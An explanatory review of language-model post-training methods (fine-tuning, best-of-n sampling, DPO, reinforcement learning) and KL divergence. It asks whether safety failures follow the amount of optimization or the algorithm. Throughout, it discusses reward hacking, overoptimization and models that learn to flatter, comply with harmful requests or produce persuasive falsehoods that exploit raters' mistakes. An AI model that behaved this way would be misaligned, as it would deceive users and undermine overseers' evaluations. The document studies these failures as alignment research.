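# Do Safety Failures in Language Models Follow the Amount of Optimization or the Training Algorithm?

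## The training methods and how a model's movement is measured

In post-training, developers adjust how a language model answers after it has learned to predict text. Much of this work is optimization, in which developers pick a score that stands for good answers, then change the model, or the way they select among its answers, to raise the score. No such score captures everything they want, so a model can gain on the score while getting worse in ways that matter for safety. It may flatter users, comply with requests it should refuse, or exploit mistakes in the score. Developers commonly use several optimization methods, and researchers disagree about whether the choice of method affects safety or only the amount of optimization matters.

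Suppose two teams start from copies of one model and optimize for the same flawed score, which rewards a confident tone slightly more than it should. One team uses reinforcement learning. The other has the model write many answers, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains on those. At the end, the reinforcement-learning model gives confident, false medical advice more often than the other model. The algorithm could be the cause. But the reinforcement-learning model could also have moved further from the starting point, in which case the other model would have become just as bad with more training. Or perhaps neither matters much, and the difference comes from the particular answers each model happened to train on. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what each method does to a model and measuring how far the model has moved.

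### The starting point and the score

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy. Researchers measure a model's movement from the reference model, which is the model before the optimization under study. The reference model has usually already had some imitation training, though Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, notes that an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint can also be used.

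In the standard recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out, the score comes from human judgments. The model writes two answers to a prompt and a person marks the better one. The result is a preference pair: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the difference between two scores matters:

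P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

When two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either. When one answer leads by one point, people prefer it 73% of the time, and when it leads by two points, they prefer it 88% of the time.

The proxy reward is the number that training or selection maximizes. It may come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the final answer or runs tests. The true reward is what the designers want, but nobody can measure it directly for every answer, so experimenters often estimate it with a large reward model in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this model the gold reward model and its output the gold reward. Gold reward models mostly rate the general quality of an answer, so a fall in gold reward does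 not necessarily mean a rise in harmful behavior.

### Five ways to optimize

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate answers written by people or by another model. It uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it only to the answer, not the prompt. Each update raises the probability of the next token in the given answer. SFT does not score the model's own answers, so the quality of the result depends on what developers put into the dataset.

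Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. For each prompt, the system draws n answers from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This requires extra computation at every use instead of during training, and developers increase the optimization by raising n. As Lambert points out, researchers can still measure how far best-of-n moves from the reference model, because the answers users see follow a different distribution from the model's own.

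In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes a batch of answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), a reward model ranks them, and developers run SFT on the highest-ranked answers, so the selection changes the model's weights. If developers repeat the cycle, with the updated model writing each new batch, the method is called expert iteration. Gao and colleagues use "rejection sampling" differently, to mean best-of-n without any training.

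Direct preference methods train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues. For each pair in a fixed dataset, DPO measures how much the policy has raised the log-probability of each answer relative to the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred answer's increase exceeds the rejected answer's by a wider margin. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. The coefficient β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference model. A variant, identity preference optimization (IPO), softens the target so that training does not treat every human label as certain.

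In policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new answers throughout training. A reward model or a checking program scores each answer, and the algorithm compares the score with a baseline, roughly the score expected for that prompt. It then makes answers that score above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to the gap. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the baseline with an additional network and removes the incentive to change any token's probability by a large amount on a single batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's scores. When the score comes from a reward model, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model being trained moves away from the reference model. Lambert reports that many developers have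 dropped this penalty when training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note that these methods would in theory all reach the same ideal policy with unlimited data and computation, then classify them by how they behave in practice. They distinguish methods that use on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model under training, from those that use a fixed dataset. They also distinguish methods by whether the update explicitly lowers the probability of bad answers, which they call a "negative gradient". Because probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of one answer always lowers that of others, but SFT does not specify which ones, while a negative gradient targets a particular answer.

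| Method | Source of the answers | What the update does | Explicit push-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed dataset | Raises the given answers | No |
| Best-of-n sampling | Reference model, at each use | Nothing; the weights stay the same | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model itself, in batches | Raises the top-scoring answers | No |
| Direct preference methods | Usually a fixed set of pairs | Raises preferred answers relative to rejected ones | Yes |
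| Policy-gradient RL | The current model, throughout | Raises answers above the baseline, lowers those below | Yes |

These places in the grid are typical, but there are exceptions. Developers can run DPO on pairs freshly sampled from the current model, and this online version belongs with the on-policy methods. The term "on-policy" is also used loosely. Lambert observes that, for preference data, it often means only that the answers come from the same family of models. The grid helps in interpreting experiments that compare methods. Comparing DPO with SFT on the preferred answers keeps the dataset fixed and adds the push-down on rejected answers. Comparing ordinary DPO with PPO also changes the source of the answers, so any difference in the result could come from that change.

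### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possible answer, take the natural logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Then average these logarithms, weighting each answer by how often the policy gives it:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(answer) × ln[policy(answer) / reference(answer)]

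The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. Take a harmful request with just two possible answers, refusing and complying. Suppose the reference model refuses 90% of the time and the policy, after training, refuses 50% of the time. Then

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

Two identical distributions would give zero. A policy that always complied would give 2.30 nats, while one that always refused would give only 0.11, because refusing was already the common answer. The formula does not account for which answer is better.

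KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of a small shift in probability. Starting from an even split between two answers, a shift of ten percentage points gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and a shift of twenty points gives 0.082, about four times as much. Gao and colleagues therefore use the square root of KL when they chart how reward changes with distance.

Swapping the two distributions changes the number. If the reference model's probabilities do the weighting, the same example gives

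0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

Researchers call KL "reverse" when the policy comes first and "forward" when the reference model comes first. Reverse KL becomes large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model almost never gave, and forward KL becomes large when the policy abandons answers that the reference model did give. Forward KL is infinite for the policy that always refuses, because that policy gives zero probability to an answer that the reference model gave one time in ten. Penalties in preference training mostly use reverse KL. Researchers often write "KL distance", which Lambert calls a colloquialism, since a true distance would be the same in both directions.

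Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so a researcher can report KL per token or for the whole answer. The whole-answer value is the expected sum of the per-token values, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains. Training software commonly estimates it token by token, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). Confusing the two measures leads to large errors. A policy that has moved by an average of 0.01 nats per token has moved 1 nat over a 100-token answer and 4 nats over a 400-token answer. If a training method makes answers four times longer, the whole-answer figure can quadruple while the per-token figure stays the same.

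Published KL values are estimates because nobody can sum over every possible answer. The usual method is to sample answers from the policy and average their log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true value cannot. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) aims to improve on this method. Researchers then average the estimates over a set of prompts, which can hide a large change in safety behavior on a few of them. If a model goes from refusing nine times in ten to always complying on one prompt in a hundred, the KL divergence on that prompt is 2.30 nats. If its behavior on the other ninety-nine doesn't change, the reported average is 0.023 nats.

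### Optimization pressure and overoptimization

Optimization pressure means how hard training or selection pushes on the proxy reward. Researchers gauge it in four ways:

- KL divergence from the reference model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, for instance, control the pressure by setting a KL budget.
- Proxy reward gained, meaning the rise in the average score since the reference model. Direct preference methods train no separate proxy reward model from which to read this figure, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) relies on KL divergence for them.
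- Samples searched, which for best-of-n is n itself. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give the standard conversion to KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among 4 answers comes to 0.64 nats, and choosing among 1,000 comes to only 5.9.
- Training steps, the number of updates to the model. A step has no fixed size, since it depends on the learning rate, the batch and the algorithm.

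The four measures can disagree because a policy can move a long way in directions that don't affect the score. Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Methods also differ in how much KL divergence they produce for the same gain in reward. The two teams in the made-up case could match their models on KL divergence and still find that one had gained far more proxy reward.

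Optimizing a proxy usually increases true reward at first. Overoptimization is the stage at which more proxy reward brings less true reward. Aouad and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and the popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is broader than overoptimization because it also applies when a score becomes a less reliable guide while true reward is still rising, but more slowly than the score suggests.

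Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model can score well on new examples too, because the problem is in the proxy used to score it. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Both are also cases of reward hacking, or getting high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reward hacking is a behavior, while overoptimization is a relation between average proxy reward and average true reward, so they need not occur together. A model can hack its reward on some prompts while its average true reward across all prompts is still rising.

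## The case that failures follow the amount of optimization

On one view, a model gets worse because developers optimized it heavily for a flawed score, and any method that optimized as heavily for the same score would have done about the same damage. If so, methods that use the same score and move a model equally far from its reference model should fail about equally. The best support for this view is the mathematical result that several of the methods lead to exactly the same policy under idealized conditions. Some of its appeal also comes from an episode in which researchers blamed reinforcement learning for a fault in a model that OpenAI had trained another way.

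### A fault blamed on the wrong method

In 2022, users of OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002 noticed that its answers lacked variety. When they asked it for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, it strongly favored 97. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that a model puts most of its probability on a few of the possible answers. OpenAI had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, so it had learned to imitate demonstrations that people had written and samples from other models that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Before this became known, people on the forum LessWrong attributed the mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is policy-gradient RL with a reward model fitted to human preferences, and for months hardly anyone questioned that explanation.

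OpenAI did use PPO for the next model, text-davinci-003, and that model did not fixate on 97. On a handful of similar prompts, neither fine-tuned model was consistently less varied than the base model they shared. These tests measured variety in the next token, which can miss sameness in whole texts, and some users found text-davinci-003's poems more monotonous than its predecessor's. RL can also cause collapse. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story from Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, about a model that the company had over-optimized for positive sentiment. The model wrote about a wedding party whatever the prompt was.

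So imitating selected samples can produce a fault that many people had considered characteristic of RL. The episode is weaker evidence that the amount of optimization caused the fault, because nobody published how far training had moved either model from its starting point. The imitated samples also came from a mix of earlier models, some of which may have been trained with RL.

### Filtering is optimization too

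Keeping only top-rated samples optimizes for a high score, and the amount of optimization is easy to calculate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a procedure that resamples until an answer reaches some threshold. If a share w of the reference model's answers reach it, the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of ln(1/w) nats from the reference model. A model that perfectly imitated the best tenth of another model's answers would therefore be 2.3 nats from that model, without any RL.

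In December 2022, Buck Shlegeris wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* that RLHF seemed no worse than other ways of getting useful work out of a model, such as filtering, where the model generates 100 answers and a second model picks one. A commenter, davidad, disagreed. Human raters reward answers that look well reasoned, and in ordinary text, looking well reasoned is somewhat correlated with being right. Davidad expected RL to break that correlation and filtering to preserve it.

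Shlegeris replied that RL with a KL penalty ends up reweighting the original distribution toward answers the overseer likes. He saw no general reason why this should exploit the raters' mistakes more than best-of-n does. He later clarified that he did not think the two policies were the same, but that nobody could say which was worse at a given level of reward without knowing how the overseer's scores and the true value of answers vary together. He was also uneasy that his argument depended on the KL penalty.

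In the same discussion, Erik Jenner argued that strong enough filtering also destroys the link. Suppose raters prefer answers that are easy to follow, and the easiest ones tend to be false. A mild filter would still remove many bad answers, but a very strict one would select the simple, false ones. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer only because people never filter hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does. Another commenter, LawrenceC, said that RL regularly finds text so improbable under the original model that best-of-n would need around e^30 samples, or ten trillion, to match it. Nobody will draw that many, and LawrenceC did not think the result would clearly be safe if they did.

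During the exchange, Jenner conceded that a weight update might strengthen whatever in the network earns high ratings without strengthening whatever tracks the truth, and that nothing comparable happens in filtering. He became less sure of this after considering the KL result. He also thought that even if RL was worse, the difference might not matter in practice if both methods failed badly.

Replying to a toy model in which RL does worse than filtering, Christiano wrote that with a KL penalty, only a limit on what the model can represent could produce that kind of mismatch. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) also considered the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitation or than conditioning a generative model (steering it with prompts or filters). He called the claim "probably false" for equally useful models, but he was uncertain, thought the differences were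 probably small and said that settling the matter would take experiments. Equal usefulness matters here, since a lightly filtered model may be safer than an RL model simply because its developers have asked less of it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

These were informal arguments, but mathematicians can prove the claim about where RL with a KL penalty ends. Take one prompt, and let r(y) be the proxy reward for answer y. Training tries to maximize

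J = Σ policy(y) × r(y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The first term is the average reward, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Since r(y) equals β × ln e^(r(y)/β), both terms fit under a single sum:

J = −β × Σ policy(y) × ln[policy(y) / (reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β))]

The expression under policy(y) would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Call its total over all answers Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the target:

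target(y) = reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting the target back into the sum gives

J = β × ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ target)

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can only change the last term, the KL divergence. J is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only when the policy equals the target, so the target is the one best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof and calls the result standard.

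The reference model in the earlier example refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. Suppose the proxy reward mistakenly scores complying one point above refusing. At β = 1, the best policy complies 23% of the time and is 0.07 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.5 it complies 45% of the time, at 0.41 nats, and at β = 0.25 it complies 86% of the time, at 1.58 nats. Best-of-n with the same score complies whenever at least one of the n samples does, which happens 47% of the time at n = 6 and 81% at n = 16. Because there are only two possible answers, any two methods that raise compliance and move equally far from the reference model must arrive at the same policy. With three or more possible answers, they can arrive at different policies.

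The same formula explains mode collapse. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022) stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Best-of-n has the same limit as n grows. So strong selection and strong RL should both reduce variety, which fits what users saw in text-davinci-002 and in the wedding-party model.

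Korbak and colleagues read the target as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Developers choose a target and then a way to approximate it. They can train the weights toward it, as RL does, or discard samples until the remaining ones resemble it. A fault in the target will appear under either method if the approximation is good. This is the strongest form of the amount view, since two policies with the same distribution over answers also have the same rates of refusal, flattery and false medical advice.

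Developers can also fix a KL budget and look for the highest reward within it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that each budget has a single best policy, which again has the form of the target. They also show that if a method stays within the budget but gains ε less reward than the best policy, the KL divergence of its policy from the best one is at most ε/β. Two methods that both come close to the highest reward for the same KL budget therefore cannot produce very different policies overall.

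### Turning the formula around: DPO

DPO comes from solving the target formula for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and rearrange:

r(y) = β × ln[policy(y) / reference(y)] + β × ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Let m be the log-ratio ln[policy/reference] for answer 1 minus the same log-ratio for answer 2. Then

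P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × m))

DPO adjusts the policy until the preference probabilities it implies match the human choices in the data. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice. The policy's own log-ratios replace the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. With perfect fitting, DPO therefore reaches the same policy as training a reward model and running RL with the same β.

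As in RL, β controls the amount of optimization. If two answers' scores differ by one point, the fitted policy must multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model, by about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Best-of-n as a reweighting

Best-of-n involves no β and no training, yet it fits the same formula. Assume that scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, and let F(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score below y. For best-of-n to return y, one of the n samples must be y and the other n − 1 must score lower. This gives

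best-of-n(y) = n × reference(y) × F(y)^(n−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same expression. At n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times more common, and a median answer about 2,000 times rarer.

F(y)^(n−1) equals e^((n−1) × ln F(y)). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-n therefore follows the target formula, with β = 1/(n − 1) and ln F(y), the logarithm of the score's quantile, as the reward. Raising n has the same effect as lowering β. For example, best-of-16 is exactly the policy that perfect RL would reach with this reward and β = 1/15.

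The same expression gives the KL divergence, which is the average of ln[n × F^(n−1)] over the answers that best-of-n returns, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln F. For these answers, F is the largest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so ln F averages −1/n. This gives the standard conversion, ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats at n = 16. The win rate is how often the chosen answer outscores a fresh answer from the reference model. The fresh answer is the best of the n + 1 samples with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% at n = 16.

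Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound for language models, because a model can give the same answer twice. Many papers have treated the formula as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2^n. The KL divergence is then at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, but the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

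A picture that Beirami and colleagues use makes the bound easy to see. The possible answers lie along a line from 0 to 1, ordered from worst to best, and each takes up a length equal to its probability. Sampling an answer is the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line, and best-of-n is the same as picking n points and keeping the rightmost. The KL divergence between the distribution of the rightmost point and that of a single random point is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Converting a point to an answer discards its position within the answer's stretch of the line. Discarding information cannot increase KL divergence, so the divergence between best-of-n's answers and the original model's is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n.

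The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most common answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. The formula is therefore safe for long, open-ended answers at moderate n. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it well off even at around 20 samples from one of Google's open Gemma models. Stock refusals could cause the same problem. In the example with the harmful request, best-of-16 has moved 1.42 nats, but the formula gives 1.84. Researchers who rely on the formula can thus conclude that best-of-n and RL have moved equally far when best-of-n has moved less.

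### Repeated selection

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning belongs to the same family if each round of training copies the selected answers perfectly. If 16 answers are split into four groups of 4, the best of the four group winners is the best of all 16. So if a model has learned to give best-of-4 answers and developers again select the best of 4, the result is equivalent to best-of-16 from the reference model. Sessa and colleagues give the general rule that M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^M. Three rounds at n = 4 are equivalent to best-of-64, which lies 3.17 nats from the reference model.

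With perfect copying, each round of expert iteration at n = 4 after the first few adds about 1.39 nats to the KL divergence from the original model. Developers who draw only four answers per prompt in each round would therefore take the model past 30 nats after 23 rounds. That is roughly the pressure that LawrenceC said nobody would ever reach by sampling. Measuring each round only against the model that started it would hide much of this movement, because each round covers 0.64 nats by that measure and three add up to 1.91. Real training copies imperfectly and would move the model less, but expert iteration is not inherently a mild method.

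### What the equivalence requires

The shared target is the model that training would produce if it worked perfectly, but developers rarely train that far. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping once KL divergence reaches some threshold often has about the same effect as an explicit penalty, and that the formal result probably does not hold in that case. Without a penalty, a fully trained model would give only the highest-scoring answers. Developers who stop early therefore get a partly trained model, and the algorithm can affect which one. Christiano accepted this in the 2022 discussion, though he thought that RL and conditioning looked similar in practice.

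The network must also be able to represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when it cannot, KL-penalized RL settles on the closest policy the network can represent, measured by reverse KL. Supervised training on selected answers minimizes forward KL instead, so it spreads probability over everything the target does, while RL concentrates on what the target does most. Sessa and colleagues compared the two objectives when training a small summarization model to imitate best-of-8, and the model trained on forward KL alone reached lower reward quantiles. Both runs had the same target but produced different results, though the experiment measured summary quality rather than safety.

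Coverage is another condition, because the target multiplies the reference model's probabilities and so cannot contain an answer that the reference model never gives. The guarantees in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) require the reference model to put enough probability on high-reward answers. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, which satisfies the mathematics but is little help to a method that must sample an answer before reinforcing it. DPO has a related problem because its loss covers only the answers in its dataset.

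Finally, the methods must maximize the same reward, which using the same reward model does not guarantee. Best-of-n depends only on how answers rank, while ordinary RL depends on the size of their scores, so one extremely high score can affect the two very differently. The methods differ even if the reference model's scores follow a normal curve, as the table shows for three policies that are each 1.84 nats from the reference model.

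| Policy | Gain in average score (standard deviations) | Win rate against the reference | Answers from the reference's bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for average score | 1.92 | 91.2% | 2.8% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 94.1% | 0.0015% |
| Resampling until an answer is in the top 16% | 1.52 | 92.0% | None |

No policy at the same KL divergence could beat best-of-16's win rate by more than about a hundredth of a percentage point. *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a general result that best-of-n approximately maximizes win rate under a KL penalty. But for average score, best-of-16 reaches only about 92% of the possible gain. Yang and colleagues prove that this gap disappears for very long answers, but they assume that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) likewise needs strong assumptions to treat best-of-n as a reweighting by the raw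 score.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to safety, if low-scoring answers include the harmful ones. At the same KL divergence, the policy that maximizes average score gives bottom-half answers nearly 2,000 times as often as best-of-16 does. Sessa and colleagues observe that a log-quantile reward penalizes bad answers much more than it favors excellent ones, and conjecture that this makes the reward harder to hack. A defender of the amount view can fairly reply that this gap comes from the difference in rewards, and that RL on the log quantile would behave like best-of-n.

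Even policies optimized for the same reward can be close overall but differ on rare answers. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with three answers, from worst to best, that have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.45 nats from this model, gives the worst answer 0.8% of the time and has a win rate of 71.7%. The policy with the highest win rate at that KL divergence, 72.4%, gives the worst answer 4.1% of the time. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.03 nats. This is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which limits the overall difference between policies but allows a fivefold difference in how often a rare failure occurs.

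Best-of-n can still fail when the score is bad. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it achieves the best possible win rate on the true reward if the reward model ranks typical pairs of answers accurately and developers tune n. If n is too large, it still selects answers that exploit the reward model. They propose a variant that penalizes answers the reference model is unlikely to give, and prove that its performance does not decay as n grows. Aminian and colleagues found that choosing among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, reduces overoptimization when the reward model is poor. Both methods change the selection rule, but they work by limiting how strongly it optimizes the score.

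## The case that the training algorithm matters

The shared target in the previous section is what training would produce if it worked perfectly. People who think the algorithm matters look at what real training does to a model, and they draw different conclusions about RL. Some argue that RL does more damage than filtering, because changing the weights can lead the model to give answers that raters reward but don't want. Others argue that RL does less damage than training on a fixed dataset, because it can reinforce only answers that the model already gives. These claims could both be true, since they compare RL with different alternatives.

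### Sampling a high score and causing one

In the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post, Davidad objected that RL breaks the link between looking well reasoned and being right. Raters may prefer an impressive fabrication to "I don't know", so RL rewards answers for looking well reasoned, and training can produce that appearance in ways unrelated to sound reasoning. Filtering only selects among answers the model would have written anyway, so looking well reasoned remains evidence of sound reasoning.

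Davidad framed this as a difference between kinds of Goodhart's law, using a classification that *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later formalized. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts directly on a proxy that was merely correlated with the goal. Garrabrant's example, in the earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, is a person who wants to be taller and starts practicing basketball because skilled players tend to be tall. Practicing won't make the person taller, but a skilled player picked at random would probably be tall. Causal Goodhart doesn't occur when people sample cases that already have a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise it.

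Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is so high that its usual correlation with the true value no longer holds. Height usually correlates with basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled at the game. Choosing the best of many samples does not prevent this failure. Garrabrant imagines drawing points from a bell curve in which proxy and true value are correlated but the outer edge has been cut off, and keeping the point with the highest proxy value. More draws improve the true value at first, but eventually the position of the edge determines which point is kept.

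Davidad thought that RLHF had a serious causal Goodhart problem that equally powerful filtering would not have. Davidad also thought that extremal Goodhart would rarely arise, because some of the answers people approve of most are also among the most useful. Rohin Shah, another commenter, expected filtering to have the worse extremal problem, because RL can raise scores by changing the model's internal mechanisms, while filtering has to find ever more extreme answers. Shah also doubted that the two kinds could be neatly separated. Reward curves may not show which one is occurring. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart in their experiments to look like regressional Goodhart, in which a high score is partly luck and so overstates the true value.

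Erik Jenner illustrated the difference with two correlated bell curves, one for an answer's score and one for its truth. If the correlation is 0.5, the top scorer among 1,000 answers is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in score and 1.62 above it in truth. A weight update could raise the average score by the same 3.24 without changing truth. That shift takes 7.0 nats of KL divergence, while the smallest shift that raises the average score that far takes 5.3 nats and also raises truth by 1.62. An effective KL penalty would therefore favor raising truth along with the score, which weakens davidad's argument wherever developers use one. Davidad felt only slightly better about RLHF after learning of the penalty, because a weak penalty would do little and a strong one would stop the model from learning much from feedback. LawrenceC replied that filtering for a high enough score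 involves the same tradeoff.

### Conditioning on a good rating

Charlie Steiner made a related case in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, written soon after Shlegeris's post. In Steiner's version of conditioning, people rate a collection of texts, and developers put each rating at the front of its text and train a model to predict the labeled texts. When a user then supplies a high rating and the start of an answer, the model continues it with text that resembles the highly rated examples.

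Steiner argued that conditioning on a rating preserves variety because the model imitates the full range of texts with that rating, whereas RLHF with a weak KL penalty removes any variation that lowers the score. Conditioning also permits quantilization, which means sampling from the better options instead of always taking the best one. If the requested rating is one that human writers regularly earn, the model produces ordinary good answers, which exploit raters' biases less than the highest-scoring possible answer would.

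Steiner conceded that conditioning tends to perform worse because it gives the model a harder problem, and that it exploits raters more as the requested rating becomes more extreme. Steiner attributed the underlying problem to the highest-scoring policies, whichever method finds them. This is close to the view that failures follow the amount of optimization, since much of conditioning's advantage would then come from requesting less extreme ratings. The mode collapse in text-davinci-002 also shows that imitating highly rated text does not guarantee variety, although OpenAI trained that model only on good examples, while Steiner's method keeps the bad ones along with their ratings.

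### A toy model in which RL does worse

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, posted a numerical example in the discussion of Buck Shlegeris's post. A model has three submodules. A tries to be true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. They produce independent, normally distributed amounts a, b and c, which the model combines using weights α, β and γ that add up to 1:

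truth T = αa + βb

persuasiveness P = αa + γc

Raters can measure only persuasiveness. For normally distributed quantities, the expected truth of an answer with persuasiveness p is

E[T | P = p] = E[T] + slope × (p − E[P])

where the slope is the covariance of T and P divided by the variance of P. The two quantities share only the term αa, so their covariance is α²σ_A², where σ_A is the standard deviation of a. The variance of P is α²σ_A² + γ²σ_C². Dividing gives

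slope = 1 / (1 + (γσ_C / ασ_A)²)

Marks's formula has the same form but omits the square, apparently by mistake. The slope is positive with or without the square, so filtering for persuasiveness also raises truth.

Let all three weights be 1/3, all variances 1, and the means of a, b and c be 1, 1 and 2. The ratio in the formula is then 1, so the missing square makes no difference and the slope is 1/2. Average persuasiveness starts at 1 and average truth at 2/3. Answers with persuasiveness 2 have an expected truth of 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17.

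Now suppose that RL can change only the weights. Average persuasiveness is α + 2γ, so the best choice is to put all the weight on C. Average persuasiveness again reaches 2, but truth is 0.

| Policy | Average persuasiveness | Average truth | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Best-of-36 | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.6 |
| Best possible policy under a KL penalty | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.3 |
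| RL on the weights, partway | 1.67 | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| RL on the weights, finished | 2.00 | 0 | Infinite |

The partway row assumes that training follows the gradient of average persuasiveness, which first shifts weight from B to C. The row shows the point at which B has no weight left. By then, RL has moved slightly further from the reference model than best-of-36 has, but its answers are less persuasive and much less true. The final KL divergence is infinite because every answer has a truth of exactly 0, a value the reference model has zero probability of producing.

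Christiano traced this example to a limit on what the model can represent. The only setting of the weights that reaches an average persuasiveness of 2 puts all the weight on C, so the model cannot produce the filtered distribution. The third row of the table supports his explanation. If training could also change the submodules, the best policy under a KL penalty would keep the weights at 1/3 and raise the averages of a and c by 1.5 each, with the same truth as filtering.

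Marks agreed that the toy model lacked this flexibility but thought a real network might also approximate the target poorly. Marks was more worried by the assumption that abilities compete for a fixed total of influence. Christiano shared the worry, because that assumption leads almost directly to the conclusion that fine-tuning makes a model more persuasive but less truthful, while conditioning improves both.

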